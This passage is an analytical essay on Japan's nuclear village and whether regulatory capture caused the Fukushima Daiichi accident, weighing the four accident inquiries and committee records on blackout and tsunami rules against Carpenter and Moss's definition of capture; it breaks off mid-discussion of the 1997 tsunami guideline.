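# Japan's "nuclear village", regulatory capture before Fukushima, and the comparison with frontier AI

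## The nuclear village and the meaning of regulatory capture

The "nuclear village" (*genshiryoku-mura*) is critics' name for the network of utilities, reactor makers, ministries, politicians, academics and media that promoted nuclear power in Japan. In March 2011, three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant suffered severe core damage. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), created by Japan's parliament, the Diet, and known as the "Diet commission", blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. It wrote of "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. People often make that charge after a disaster and seldom prove it, so it matters what the term covers and what would count as evidence. The same questions arise for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at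 a given time, which a few companies build and a small community of experts assesses.

### The accident

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a great earthquake struck north-eastern Japan. At Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on the Pacific coast owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and without cooling it eventually melts. The earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, so it depended on emergency diesel generators. The tsunami peaked about fifty minutes after the earthquake. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, and the water reached about 14 metres and wrecked generators, seawater pumps and wiring.

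Units 1, 2 and 4 lost all power, including batteries, and Unit 3's batteries lasted less than two days. Operators worked by flashlight, without working gauges. According to TEPCO's own analysis, core damage began in Unit 1 that evening, in Unit 3 on the morning of 13 March and in Unit 2 on the evening of 14 March. Explosions tore open the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. The government widened its evacuation zone from 3 to 20 kilometres within a day, and about 150,000 people left their homes. The Diet commission estimated the release of radioactive material at about a sixth of Chernobyl's, in iodine equivalent.

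### Who belonged to the village

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the Japanese government turned to nuclear power for energy security, but it left private companies to build and run the plants. These companies were regional monopolies, and the largest was TEPCO, which supplied Tokyo. Suzuki, in *Creating the "shape of this country"*, the conclusion of a ten-year review of the accident, describes the arrangement as national policy in private hands and points out that it never settled whether the state or the company would be responsible for a serious accident. The utilities wanted the state to let them keep their reactors running without expensive alterations to old plants or new rules that opponents could cite in court. They pursued this together through their lobbying association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC).

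The reactor makers, mainly Toshiba, Hitachi and Mitsubishi, wanted orders. They also employed many of the engineers whose knowledge utilities and ministries relied on. The economy and trade ministry (METI) wanted secure electricity and, increasingly, exports. According to Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown*, a commentary written soon after the accident, METI helped launch a joint company, led by TEPCO, to sell reactors to developing countries.

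From 2001 METI also housed the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). An official at NISA therefore policed an industry that his own ministry was trying to expand. He needed technical information that mostly sat with the operators, and he had little to gain from a finding that a plant his agency had approved was unsafe. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), sat outside METI in the Cabinet Office, wrote the safety guidelines and reviewed NISA's work. On paper Japan thus had a regulator and a check on the regulator. (Both disappeared in 2012, when the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced them.)

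University nuclear engineering departments supplied the specialists needed to write guidelines, and gave the village graduates, committee members and scientific authority. They looked to the industry and the ministries for much of their research money, access to plants and data, and jobs for their students. Critics also say the village withheld grants and promotions from researchers who dissented, but supporting that claim requires records of particular careers.

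Politicians could offer laws and budgets, and hoped for contributions and for projects in their districts. Newspapers and broadcasters wanted the utilities' advertising and access to their executives. Host towns also had a stake, sometimes a very large one. In *Fukushima and the Crisis of Democracy*, an interview with Murakami Tatsuya, the former mayor of Tōkaimura, the interviewer puts the town's annual budget at 16.6 billion yen, about a third of it from business connected with the nuclear plant. Murakami still came out against nuclear power while in office. His position was surprising given that money, and it shows that people's sources of income don't always predict their opinions.

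Critics chose the word "village" with some malice. It suggests people who live off the same land and settle their quarrels among themselves, and it recalls *murahachibu*, the old practice of shunning a household that broke ranks. *Hooked on Nuclear Power* records that the phrase spread after March 2011. The people it labelled could describe their closeness as efficient government, since Japan had decided that it needed reactors and only so many people understood them. Members of the village also fought over policy, sometimes bitterly. The term is convenient shorthand, but showing that a professor belonged to the village does not establish that he bent a safety rule.

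### The safety myth

The village assured the public that nuclear power was safe, and this assurance became a claim that a severe accident could not happen. Japanese writers call this the safety myth. Suzuki adopts an earlier private inquiry's account, in which the myth had two layers. One was a social taboo against talking about nuclear disaster, and beneath it were the interests of those who promoted nuclear power. According to this account, the public gave up greater safety in exchange for a "small peace of mind".

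The myth that reactors were already safe misled people, and it also made a new safety rule look like an admission that existing reactors were unsafe. If officials had acknowledged some risk, a rule requiring better flood protection would simply be an improvement. When they have instead promised safety, residents may ask what else they haven't been told, and a plaintiff may cite the rule in court as proof that a nearby plant is inadequate. A regulator who gave that assurance himself will find it awkward to retract.

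In 2006, the NSC began to revise its disaster-prevention guidelines to match new international standards. The Diet commission found that the NSC feared the revision might worry residents who had heard for years that nuclear power was safe, and that their worries might feed opposition to a project then under way to burn plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors. The revision was still unfinished when the tsunami came. The same fear limited the government's national emergency drills, which never assumed a severe accident. The commission judged that the drills had become largely cosmetic.

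The safety myth is ambiguous evidence of capture. The utilities may have pressed the regulators to keep repeating it. But the regulators may also have been constrained by their own promises of safety to one host town after another, and would have resisted new rules even without lobbying. The commission described both TEPCO fighting new regulation through FEPC and regulators reluctant to regulate because they had committed themselves to the idea that the plants were safe. TEPCO's lobbying is evidence of capture, but the regulators' commitment would have slowed regulation even without capture.

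### What counts as capture

Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?* calls capture a "rather undisciplined political idea". The book it reviews, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), tries to make the idea more precise. It defines regulation as captured when it consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, an industry has not captured a regulator merely by benefiting from a regulation, because the benefit might come from chance, from a mistake, or from a rule that serves the public and also happens to suit the industry.

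From the definition they derive a test with three parts. Someone who alleges capture should:

1. give an account of the public interest that is "defeasible", meaning that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show action and intent on the industry's part, effective enough "to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift".

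Claims of capture usually fail on the third part, and Carpenter and Moss think that critics then substitute evidence of motive. They compare this to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard a father and son quarrelling bitterly days before the father was killed. The quarrel gives the police reason to investigate the son, but it is not enough to convict him. A favourite document of capture scholars has the same weakness. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older it grew, the more it would take the railroads' view. The letter shows only that one interested observer expected the railroads to capture the commission, but scholars have long quoted it as proof that they did.

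This standard is demanding. Carpenter and Moss concede that it may miss real cases of capture, and they doubt that even the textbook American example, the old Civil Aeronautics Board, fully meets it. They accept this risk because they think false diagnoses are now far more common than missed ones. A government might still reasonably act on less than full proof when a missed diagnosis could lead to a meltdown, but acting on a suspicion of capture doesn't establish that capture occurred.

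Carpenter and Moss make two further distinctions that fit the Japanese case. The first is between "weak" and "strong" capture. Capture is weak when the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better to abolish or wholly replace the system. The second distinction concerns what firms want from regulation. In the classic twentieth-century theory, firms use regulation to keep competitors out. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms want less regulation, and get rules that are weaker, later or less firmly enforced than the public interest requires. Japan's utilities are accused of this second kind.

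The Japanese investigators used the word more loosely. The Diet commission described regulatory capture as a state in which oversight of the industry "effectively ceases", which identifies the result but not the cause. Suzuki attributes capture to operators knowing more than the regulator and using that advantage to control it and weaken its rules. His account is closer to the strict definition, though operators can know more than a regulator without using that knowledge against it.

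Even the first part of the test is hard to meet. Cheap electricity and freedom from imported oil are also public interests, and METI could sincerely have weighed them against the cost of a higher seawall. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) argues, in discussing American bank regulation before 2008, that a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy, because policies are bets. A critic has to show that the policy was against the public interest "as knowable at the time". Evidence of capture at Fukushima might therefore come from what the utilities and officials knew about tsunamis before March 2011, but not from the flooding of the plant alone.

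Influence may also have run the other way, from the government to the industry. The Diet commission described TEPCO as manipulating its regulators, but also as obeying METI and relying on it. If a ministry wants reactors for its own reasons and goes easy on the companies that run them, the public may be just as badly protected as under regulatory capture. This would not meet the strict definition of capture, however, because the state would be neglecting safety for the sake of its energy policy, and the industry would benefit without being the cause.

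### Too few people, too little skill, or the same way of thinking

A regulator can fail for reasons other than capture. A Brookings commentary on the accident distinguished three kinds of failure: too few resources, poor management or outdated technical knowledge, and capture. It found no sign that NISA was short of resources and attributed the failure to the other two. That conclusion deserves only modest weight, because the commentary appeared before the official inquiries had reported, gave no staffing or budget figures for NISA, and blamed NISA for ignoring warnings since the 1980s, although the agency was created in 2001.

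The distinction itself is sound, and it matters because the remedies differ. An agency with too few inspectors needs money, and one with poorly trained inspectors needs better training and better recruits. Neither remedy will help much if the inspectors already know what is wrong and the industry has talked them out of saying so.

The three are not easy to tell apart. A record of errors that all favour the industry does not distinguish capture from incompetence, because an agency that lacks people or skill mostly does too little, and too little regulation usually suits the industry. Better evidence of capture comes from cases in which officials recognised a danger, had the power to act, began to act, and then stopped after the industry intervened.

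The three can also reinforce one another. The Diet commission wrote that the regulators' lack of expertise had "resulted in" capture, which is plausible, because an official who cannot check a calculation has to trust the company that made it. But while this weakness made capture possible, it isn't evidence that anyone took advantage of it.

The hardest case is cultural capture, the law professor James Kwak's term for influence that works through unstated assumptions shared by regulator and industry, and so needs no bribes or threats. Kwak argues that regulators more readily accept a position from people they see as members of their own group, people they regard as higher in status, and people in their social circle. He describes a meeting at a bank where an executive mistook an official from a US bank regulator for a member of the new consumer protection bureau, and the official replied,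 "No, I'm one of you."

Kwak cites experiments as support. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though platoons were assigned randomly. In a bargaining game, players made better offers to people labeled "stars" from a trivia quiz. A safety agency is a different setting with far higher stakes. But the conditions Kwak describes are easy to imagine in Japan, where an official, a utility engineer and a professor might have attended the same lectures.

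Cultural capture is hard to prove. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a blog post announcing his chapter, Kwak (2013) said the hard part of writing it was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In the chapter he grants that it will usually be impossible to show that cultural capture decided an outcome, and that it need not be capture in the strict sense. For Carpenter and Moss, cultural capture, like any other kind, requires that firms deliberately set out to shape how regulators think, for their own benefit and to the public's detriment.

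The main difficulty in establishing capture among the university engineers is that a professor on a guideline committee may have believed in nuclear power long before any utility paid for his research, and may have sincerely argued the utilities' case. His vote could still weaken a rule, but calling that capture would require showing what the utilities did, for instance that they chose him for the committee because of his views or supplied the text he defended.

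### What each kind of evidence can establish

Inquiry findings can provide evidence on all three parts of the test, since a commission with legal powers can get documents and witnesses that nobody else can. But the findings are conclusions, written in the inquiry's own vocabulary and with knowledge of the disaster, and their weight depends on the records and interviews that support them.

Committee files are the most direct evidence for the second and third parts. If a draft rule is strict one month and lenient the next, and the utilities sent a letter in between, the file records both the shift and the industry's action. Whether the stricter draft was better still needs a separate argument.

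Financial and career records show motive and opportunity. A research grant from a utility, or *amakudari*, the move of a retired official into a job at a company he used to oversee, gives one party a reason to please the other. Such evidence can never prove capture by itself under Carpenter and Moss's standard, but it can help an investigator decide which files to examine.

Sworn testimony can establish what particular people knew and intended, and when, which the first and third parts both require. But testimony in a trial of TEPCO executives mainly concerns what the company did about a tsunami estimate. A company can neglect a known danger without influencing its regulator, so the testimony is relevant to capture only where it covers the company's dealings with officials and experts.

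Comparison with other plants and countries helps with the first part, because it shows what engineers and regulators elsewhere thought reasonable at the same time and with similar knowledge. It can also weaken the rival explanation that the regulator lacked staff or skill, if a regulator with no more of either imposed a stricter rule. But the comparison cannot show who was responsible for the difference.

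## What the accident inquiries found

By the end of July 2012, four inquiries had reported on the accident, set up separately by the Cabinet, the Diet, a group of private citizens and TEPCO. Each of these expected the others to be biased, according to Lukner and Sakaki (2013), who compared the four reports in *Lessons From Fukushima*. All four inquiries agreed that preparations for an accident on this scale had been inadequate, but they disagreed about why. Only the Diet commission made regulatory capture central to its explanation.

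### How the Diet commission worked

In May 2011 Prime Minister Kan Naoto, of the Democratic Party of Japan, set up the first inquiry and chose its members himself. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), then in opposition, had promoted the building of all Japan's reactors when it was in government, and Lukner and Sakaki report that the party feared Kan's inquiry would blame it. With two smaller parties, the LDP pushed through a law creating the commission as a rival inquiry that answered to the Diet.

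This origin gives some reason to trust the finding of capture. The LDP had governed for most of the years in which utilities and regulators grew close, so the party that pressed hardest for the inquiry had little to gain from that conclusion. (The commission's harsh criticism of Kan's conduct during the emergency suited it better.)

A panel of 30 lawmakers chose the commission's ten members. Kurokawa Kiyoshi, a medical doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan, chaired it. The others were a second doctor, a seismologist, a chemist, two lawyers, a former ambassador, a science journalist, a "social system designer" and the head of the chamber of commerce in Ōkuma, the town that hosted the plant. In about six months, the commission held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people, visited nuclear plants nine times and sent three teams abroad. It opened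 all 19 of its meetings to the public and broadcast all but the first online in Japanese and English, though Lukner and Sakaki note that it heard some key witnesses in private.

The commission could request documents, and if someone refused, it could ask the Diet to use its own investigative powers. It found that whenever regulators considered a new rule, they asked what the utilities wanted. In one case officials told the utilities that they did not need to plan for a station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, and then asked them to write the justification. NISA failed to respond to several requests for the evidence, and the commission obtained it only by exercising its legal right to demand it.

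Agencies under investigation hold back papers for many reasons, so NISA's silence doesn't prove much. The exchange is better evidence, because it shows a regulator and an industry settling a safety question between them. According to the commission, though, the officials had made up their minds before they asked the utilities for arguments. This was collusion, but it would count as capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense only if the utilities had also done something earlier to persuade the officials.

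### What the commission meant by capture

The commission argued that utilities and regulators shared an interest in keeping the existing reactors running because both had vouched for the plants. They therefore avoided, compromised on or postponed anything that threatened to stop the reactors. The industry defended this position with the agencies and "in the academic world" mainly through FEPC, the utilities' lobbying association.

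In the full report, as Lukner and Sakaki quote it, the commission described regulators and utilities looking for compromises that would "maintain the appearance as regulation" while the reactors kept running. It concluded that regulator and regulated had in effect changed places, and it called the regulators "prisoners" of the power companies. (The Japanese expression for regulatory capture, *kisei no toriko*, contains the word for a captive.)

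The commission gave two examples: the weakening of a revised guideline on earthquake-resistant design, and the talks on measures against severe accidents, which regulators had left to the utilities' discretion since the early 1990s. From 2010 the regulators leaned towards making such measures compulsory, and the utilities lobbied hard through FEPC to delay this. The industry's action and motive are both fairly clear in this case. It is harder to say how far the lobbying changed what the regulators would have done, because the tsunami came before the regulators had finished.

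The commission criticized academics severely but gave few specifics. It described "a cozy relationship between the operators, the regulators and academic scholars" and called it totally inappropriate, but it named no professor and cited no grant or committee vote where its English summary makes this charge. It came closest to an example with the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose method for estimating tsunami heights NISA adopted as a standard. The commission found that the society had settled the method through an unclear process, with improper involvement by the utilities. It also demanded serious self-examination from the "many experts" who had helped to promote nuclear power. Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (2013) later quoted that passage in reference material on voluntary safety improvements. Readers who want to know what the academics did will have to consult the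 committee files.

The conclusions of the commission's English summary refer to collusion but do not use the phrase "nuclear village". Kurokawa wrote of "a tightly knit elite". The private inquiry's report does use the phrase, and it includes politicians and nuclear engineers among the village's members.

### Captured, or out of its depth?

Taken alone, the commission's claim that a lack of expertise "resulted in" capture describes incompetence, since officials who can't judge a tsunami study may well delay acting on it even if nobody lobbies them.

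Some of the commission's evidence fits that reading. NISA accepted the civil engineers' tsunami method without checking whether it was valid, as one would expect if its officials didn't know how.

In 2006 the NSC issued a stricter guideline on earthquakes, and NISA ordered the utilities to check their existing plants against it, a review known as the "backcheck". The official deadline was June 2009. TEPCO's early results showed that Fukushima Daiichi needed many reinforcements, and the company internally moved its own deadline to January 2016. NISA also recognised that TEPCO had to finish the review and reinforce the plant, but it didn't press the company to do so. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had added no reinforcements to Units 1, 2 or 3. NISA and TEPCO had also both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power.

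Lack of expertise was not the main reason that officials who knew these things failed. They may have lacked authority or nerve, or not wanted to embarrass an agency that had vouched for the plants. The commission's phrase combines two kinds of failure that its own examples separate. NISA seems not to have known enough about the tsunami method, but in the backcheck it knew about the problem and failed to follow up.

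Even in the backcheck, the commission's evidence is stronger for collusion than for capture, because the commission insisted that NISA had its own reasons for going along.

### The seven recommendations

The commission ended with seven recommendations:

1. The Diet should create a permanent committee to supervise the nuclear regulator, with independent experts to advise it.
2. The government should reform its crisis management, with a single chain of command and a clear division of duties between central government, local government and the plant's operator.
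3. The government should pay for the diagnosis and treatment of long-term health effects, keep monitoring contamination, and give residents enough information to make their own decisions.
4. The government should set rules for its dealings with the utilities and disclose those dealings. The utilities should stop using FEPC to negotiate with regulators, and should accept on-site investigation by a monitoring body that the Diet appoints.
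5. The new regulator should be independent of the utilities, of politics and of the bodies that promote nuclear power. It should keep the utilities out of its decisions, publish minutes of its meetings with them, hire staff who meet international standards, and apply without exception the "no-return rule", which bars officials from going back to the ministries they came from.
6. Lawmakers should rewrite the nuclear laws to meet international standards and apply new safety rules to old reactors.
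7. The Diet should develop a system of independent commissions, drawn largely from the private sector, to investigate questions that remain open.

The fifth recommendation addresses both explanations of what had gone wrong. Better-qualified staff would help an agency that lacked expertise, while published minutes and the no-return rule guard against capture.

The commission also relied heavily on the Diet. The Cabinet's fiscal 2020 report on measures taken in response to the commission's recommendations classifies the first, the seventh and part of the fourth as addressed to the Diet. Relying on the Diet makes sense if the danger comes from ministries and utilities, but less sense if politicians also belonged to the nuclear village, as the private inquiry thought.

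### What the other inquiries concluded

| Inquiry | Final report | People interviewed | Main explanation for the poor preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private commission | February 2012 | More than 300 | A safety myth upheld by the nuclear village; weak regulators with overlapping duties |
| TEPCO | June 2012 | About 600, all employees | A tsunami too large to anticipate |
| Diet commission | July 2012 | 1,167 | Collusion and regulatory capture |
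| Cabinet committee | July 2012 | 772 | A safety myth; regulators short of capacity |

Hatamura Yōtarō, a professor emeritus at Tokyo University who studied how things fail, chaired the Cabinet's inquiry. Its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, 2012) concentrated on the emergency response and was strongest on engineering. For example, it showed by comparing Fukushima Daiichi with its sister plant, Fukushima Daini, that operators at Daiichi's Unit 3 had shut down one cooling system before another was ready, leaving the reactor without water for more than six hours.

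The committee could not compel anyone to cooperate, and it held its hearings behind closed doors because Hatamura thought people would reveal more in private. In its *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, it judged that both TEPCO and NISA had taken insufficient precautions against tsunamis and severe accidents, but it did not examine the close ties between them. Lukner and Sakaki find the committee ambiguous about why the regulators failed, and conclude from scattered passages that it considered them too small, too short of technical knowledge and too weak relative to the utilities. The committee traced the root of the problem to the safety myth, which had left both the utilities and the state unable to see a meltdown as a real possibility. It blamed this shared belief rather than capture of the regulator by any particular group. Yet it recommended an independent regulator separate from the promotion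 of nuclear power, which suggests that its members knew more about the ties between TEPCO and NISA than they chose to write.

Funabashi Yōichi, a former editor of the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, organised the private commission through a new think tank that refused money from parties directly involved in the accident. He also decided against working with a university, because he believed that the utilities and FEPC had considerable influence over universities through subsidies. He was well informed, but testing that belief would require financial records. TEPCO's top executives refused to give the commission interviews or documents.

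The private commission traced the safety myth back to the 1950s, when the government began to present nuclear power as a "dream energy". It gave two further reasons for lax oversight. The utilities had far more money and technical knowledge than the agencies, whose career system favoured generalists over specialists, and nobody had clearly divided the work between NISA and the NSC. The commission's report helps explain why the regulators were easy to capture, and the Diet commission's report complements it by describing what the utilities then did.

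The three outside inquiries agreed that the accident was preventable, but they were not fully independent, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be. The private commission took much of its technical account from the Cabinet committee's interim report. The private commission's first chairman, Kurokawa, left when the Diet's inquiry offered him the same post.

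### TEPCO changes its mind

Eight employees under an executive vice-president wrote TEPCO's report. They argued that the company could not have anticipated the tsunami, and pointed out that its safety measures had passed every government inspection. They also blamed NISA for not passing on an American safety order issued after the September 2001 attacks. That complaint had some merit, since the Diet commission also thought the order might have prevented the accident if NISA had passed it on and TEPCO had acted on it.

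TEPCO appointed seven outside experts to verify the work. Their chairman, Yagawa Genki, an emeritus professor of engineering at Tokyo University, attended none of the hundreds of hearings. According to Lukner and Sakaki, he compared himself to a private tutor with no authority, admitted he could not say his panel had done its job sufficiently, and explained that he had met TEPCO's people and they were not the kind who lie. This is the clearest example in the four inquiries of an academic deferring to the industry, but it dates from after the accident and concerns one professor whom the company had hired, so it cannot show how university engineers behaved on safety committees.

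The report angered the public, and within months TEPCO began to abandon it. In October 2012 a reform task force under the company's president conceded that TEPCO could have prevented the disaster. The task force said the company had known that safety improvements were necessary but had held back for fear of the political, economic and legal consequences. In December a member of the task force accepted the Diet commission's charge that the company had "bad habits", including collusive ties with regulators. The following March TEPCO's review and reform plan (2013) included analyses of the root causes of its failures over severe accidents and tsunami heights.

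A company's confession is usually good evidence because it runs against the company's interest, but TEPCO also wanted permission to restart its reactors at Kashiwazaki and needed to look as if it had changed. This makes its general admissions about culture and bad habits somewhat weaker evidence. The admission about motive is harder to dismiss, because the Diet commission had also found that fear of lawsuits and lost production was behind the lobbying. That admission still concerns TEPCO's conduct at its own plant more than its dealings with its regulator. Okuyama, in *TEPCO and its governance*, the ten-year review's chapter on the company, asks what exactly TEPCO had reflected on. He credits the later criminal investigation and trials with revealing that its management put off tsunami protection, and judges the company's reform to be "still only midway".

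### "Made in Japan"

The best-known passage in the Diet commission's report is the chairman's message at the front of the English summary. In it, Kurokawa called the accident "a disaster 'Made in Japan'" and found its fundamental causes in Japanese culture: reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority, "groupism" and insularity. He wrote that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have produced the same result.

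Critics replied that this explanation excuses the people responsible, because it is hard to blame officials for letting the backcheck deadline pass if anyone brought up in Japan would have done the same. They also objected that regulatory capture happens everywhere. American scholars developed the theory by studying American railroads and airlines, and nobody blames those cases on reflexive obedience. The motives that the commission itself found among the utilities are not peculiar to Japan either, since a power company in any country would rather avoid rebuilding old plants or giving its opponents arguments to use in court.

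In his message, Kurokawa responds to the first complaint but not the second. He acknowledged that the report harshly criticises many individuals and organisations, but wrote that its purpose was to learn and not to lay blame, and he asked all citizens to reflect on their own responsibility. The commission also concluded that replacing a few people would leave the root causes in place. So he meant to extend responsibility to more people, not to excuse those in charge. This is a fair reply, although responsibility shared by a whole nation puts rather little pressure on any one official.

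The Japanese digest of the report gives a different explanation. In it, Kurokawa traces regulatory capture to the years of rapid growth, when politicians, bureaucrats and business pursued national policy as one. He cites almost fifty years of one-party rule, and organisations that hired graduates straight from university, promoted them by seniority and kept them for life. People who rose through this system learned to follow precedent and protect the organisation. He also mentions a Japanese "mindset", by which he means the habit of taking these arrangements for granted.

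The Japanese version is much better because it can be tested. An official who expects to spend his whole career in one ministry has a lot to lose by embarrassing it, and that should be true in any country that runs its civil service the same way. The Japanese version is also the authoritative one, because a notice with the English translation, in the copy on Mediaterre, gives precedence to the Japanese text. Lukner and Sakaki leave the chairman's message out of their comparison because it may not represent the views of all the members. The finding of regulatory capture doesn't depend on the message, and the seven recommendations concern laws and institutions, which would make little sense as a remedy if the fault lay in the national character.

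### Reasons for caution

The commission declared that the direct causes of the accident "were all foreseeable". Warnings look clearer after a disaster than they did at the time, but the commission's best evidence does not depend on hindsight, because the missed deadline and the shared knowledge about flooding both date from before March 2011. Hindsight is a bigger problem for the commission's choice of episodes. An inquiry into one accident will naturally look for the rules that failed, and the commission said little about disputes that the utilities lost. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires regulation to favour the industry consistently or repeatedly, and showing this would mean counting the regulators' victories as well.

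The commission also had only six months to reconstruct decades of rule-making. It concentrated on witnesses who held responsible positions at the time of the accident, although some of the important decisions had been made twenty years earlier. Its findings on those decisions depend mostly on surviving documents, and it complained that NISA had kept no records of some of its dealings over tsunami defences.

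One member of the commission, the seismologist Ishibashi Katsuhiko, had criticised the earthquake safety of Japan's nuclear plants before the accident. Only this commission held that the earthquake might have damaged vital equipment in Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. The Cabinet committee thought that the tsunami had most likely done the damage, the private commission called earthquake damage "unlikely", and TEPCO ruled it out. Nobody could inspect the equipment because of the radiation. It is reasonable to suspect that Ishibashi had some influence on his commission's position, though it presented earthquake damage only as a possibility and asked for a third party to investigate.

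There is much less reason to discount the finding of regulatory capture because of him. That finding rests on documents and interviews about lobbying, and would hold even if the earthquake had damaged nothing in Unit 1. If the commission had excluded everyone with a record of criticism, it would also have had trouble finding a seismologist who understood the safety rules and had no stake in defending them.

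## Committee files: how industry shaped the safety rules

The finding of capture rests on lobbying papers and committee records about a handful of rules, which different bodies wrote over two decades. The Diet commission treated them as one pattern, but the utilities got what they wanted on some rules, failed on others, and in one case didn't know there was anything to oppose. It therefore makes sense to apply Carpenter and Moss's test (public interest, shift in policy, action by the industry) to each rule separately.

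### Station blackout

In a station blackout, operators have roughly until the batteries run out and the remaining water boils away to restore power. Miyasaka (2021), in *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?*, cites an American analysis of one reactor, Peach Bottom 2. With six hours of battery cooling, the water would sink to the top of the fuel after 15 to 17 hours, and the core would start to melt about two hours later.

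Japan's rule covered only short blackouts. The NSC's guideline on reactor design required a plant to shut down safely and cool its reactor through a brief loss of alternating current, which officials took to mean at least 30 minutes. According to the official commentary, designers did not need to consider a long blackout, because workers would restore the power lines or repair the emergency generators. The requirement itself came unchanged from a guideline of 1977. (The Japan Times dates the NSC's revised guideline to 1990, Miyasaka to August 1991.)

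In 1991 the NSC set up a working group on blackouts, made up of five experts, with employees of TEPCO and Kansai Electric also taking part. *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (The Japan Times, 2012) reports that in October 1992 the NSC's secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why nobody needed to plan for blackouts of more than 30 minutes. TEPCO replied that plants would be safe enough if operators managed them properly, and cited the reliability of their emergency power. Kansai Electric said the risk was extremely low and did not belong in the guideline. The working group used a text by TEPCO in its report, and the guideline did not change. The NSC released the papers only in June 2012. An official said the secretariat had forgotten to disclose them, and the NSC's chairman, Madarame Haruki, apologised for the utilities'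 part in the drafting.

The Diet commission's English summary attributes this episode to NISA, which did not exist until 2001. The commission's Japanese report, which takes precedence, names the NSC and the year 1993, which fits the working group's report date of 11 June 1993. The English summary also states that NISA ignored several requests for the evidence, but the corresponding Japanese passage doesn't mention this. The mistake matters because NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, while the NSC was supposed to be the independent check. The NSC's own secretariat, then part of the Science and Technology Agency, asked the companies to supply its reasons.

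By 1993 there was a respectable case for a stricter rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had issued one in June 1988, as its *Item 44 station blackout former USI* records, and France had acted earlier. The Japanese working group noted this in its report. It also advised utilities to train their operators for blackouts and to estimate how likely a blackout was to damage the core at each plant. But the group judged that Japan's power supplies were more reliable than those abroad and that engineers could restore them quickly. That argument is reasonable for a broken line or a generator that won't start, but weak for a flood, which can disable every generator at once and keep the repair crew away.

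Miyasaka, a former employee of the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, complains that everyone forgot the group's advice. The advice never had much chance because nobody had to follow it. In May 1992 another NSC panel had recommended that utilities take measures against severe accidents voluntarily.

A shift in policy is harder to find. The NSC had excused plants from planning for long blackouts before TEPCO wrote anything for the working group. At most, the utilities prevented a change in 1992, and the secretariat had already assumed in its letter that there would be none. Utility employees had been taking part in the group's work and may have pressed their case before the letter was written, but the letter is not evidence that they did.

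Madarame suggested another explanation to the Diet commission in February 2012. He admitted that the NSC's guidelines were defective and said they had been written so that plants could be built. Officials who write rules to fit the plants they are expected to approve do not need a utility to persuade them. The blackout papers therefore remain better evidence of collusion than of capture.

### The American order that NISA kept to itself

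On 25 February 2002, in response to the September 2001 attacks, the NRC issued a security order to American nuclear plants. Section B.5.b required every plant to keep equipment and train staff for a total loss of power. NISA learned of these measures but did not tell the utilities. The Diet commission accepted that some of the information was sensitive for defence reasons, but argued that NISA could have passed on the necessary parts and required the utilities to act on them.

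This omission may have done more harm than any lobbying, since the order dealt with the situation TEPCO's operators faced in March 2011. But it was not capture, because the utilities did nothing to bring it about, and TEPCO later complained of it. NISA's officials may have been too cautious about secrecy, or may not have seen how a counter-terrorism measure was relevant to earthquakes and tsunamis.

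NISA may have kept quiet because it expected the utilities to resent the expense, but in that case the industry itself would not have acted. The NSC also tolerated gaps without any known pressure. Nuclear engineers arrange safeguards in layers, so that if one fails the next still protects the public, and international standards recognise five layers. The Diet commission learned from witnesses that the NSC knew Japan's measures covered only three and had not acted on it.

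### The 1997 tsunami guideline

TEPCO originally designed Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height measured nearby after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. In 1994, after a tsunami off Hokkaido, the company raised the figure to 3.5 metres, also based on past tsunamis.

In 1997 the ministries responsible for coastal disasters adopted a stricter principle. Planners were to prepare for the higher of two tsunamis: the largest well-documented one of the past, or the one that the largest earthquake conceivable on current knowledge would cause. *Four cases of interference by electric power industry in earthquake risk evaluation*, a short conference abstract by the journalist Soeda Takashi, gives the resulting tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi as 8.6 metres.

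Soeda reports that FEPC tried to stop this. It pressed the guideline's secretariat, through the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, to change the passage on the largest possible tsunami. It also wanted the ministries not to announce the maximum heights, to avoid "a social disorder".

In response to the guideline, TEPCO arrived at a much lower figure in 1998, 4.7 to 4.8 metres, according to the Science Council of Japan's 2019 report on tsunami defences at nuclear plants. Yagawa Genki, who chaired the committee behind the report, had also chaired TEPCO's panel of outside experts in 2012, so the report is unlikely to be biased against the company. Soeda's abstract does not give the calculation behind 8.6 metres, and it is not clear which assumptions account for the gap. At 4.8 metres, water would rise past the base of the emergency seawater pumps, which carry heat from the reactors to the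 sea, but would not reach their motors. TEPCO concluded that it needed to do nothing. At 8.6 metres, the motors would be under water, although the wave would still fall short of the 10-metre ground around Units 1 to 4.

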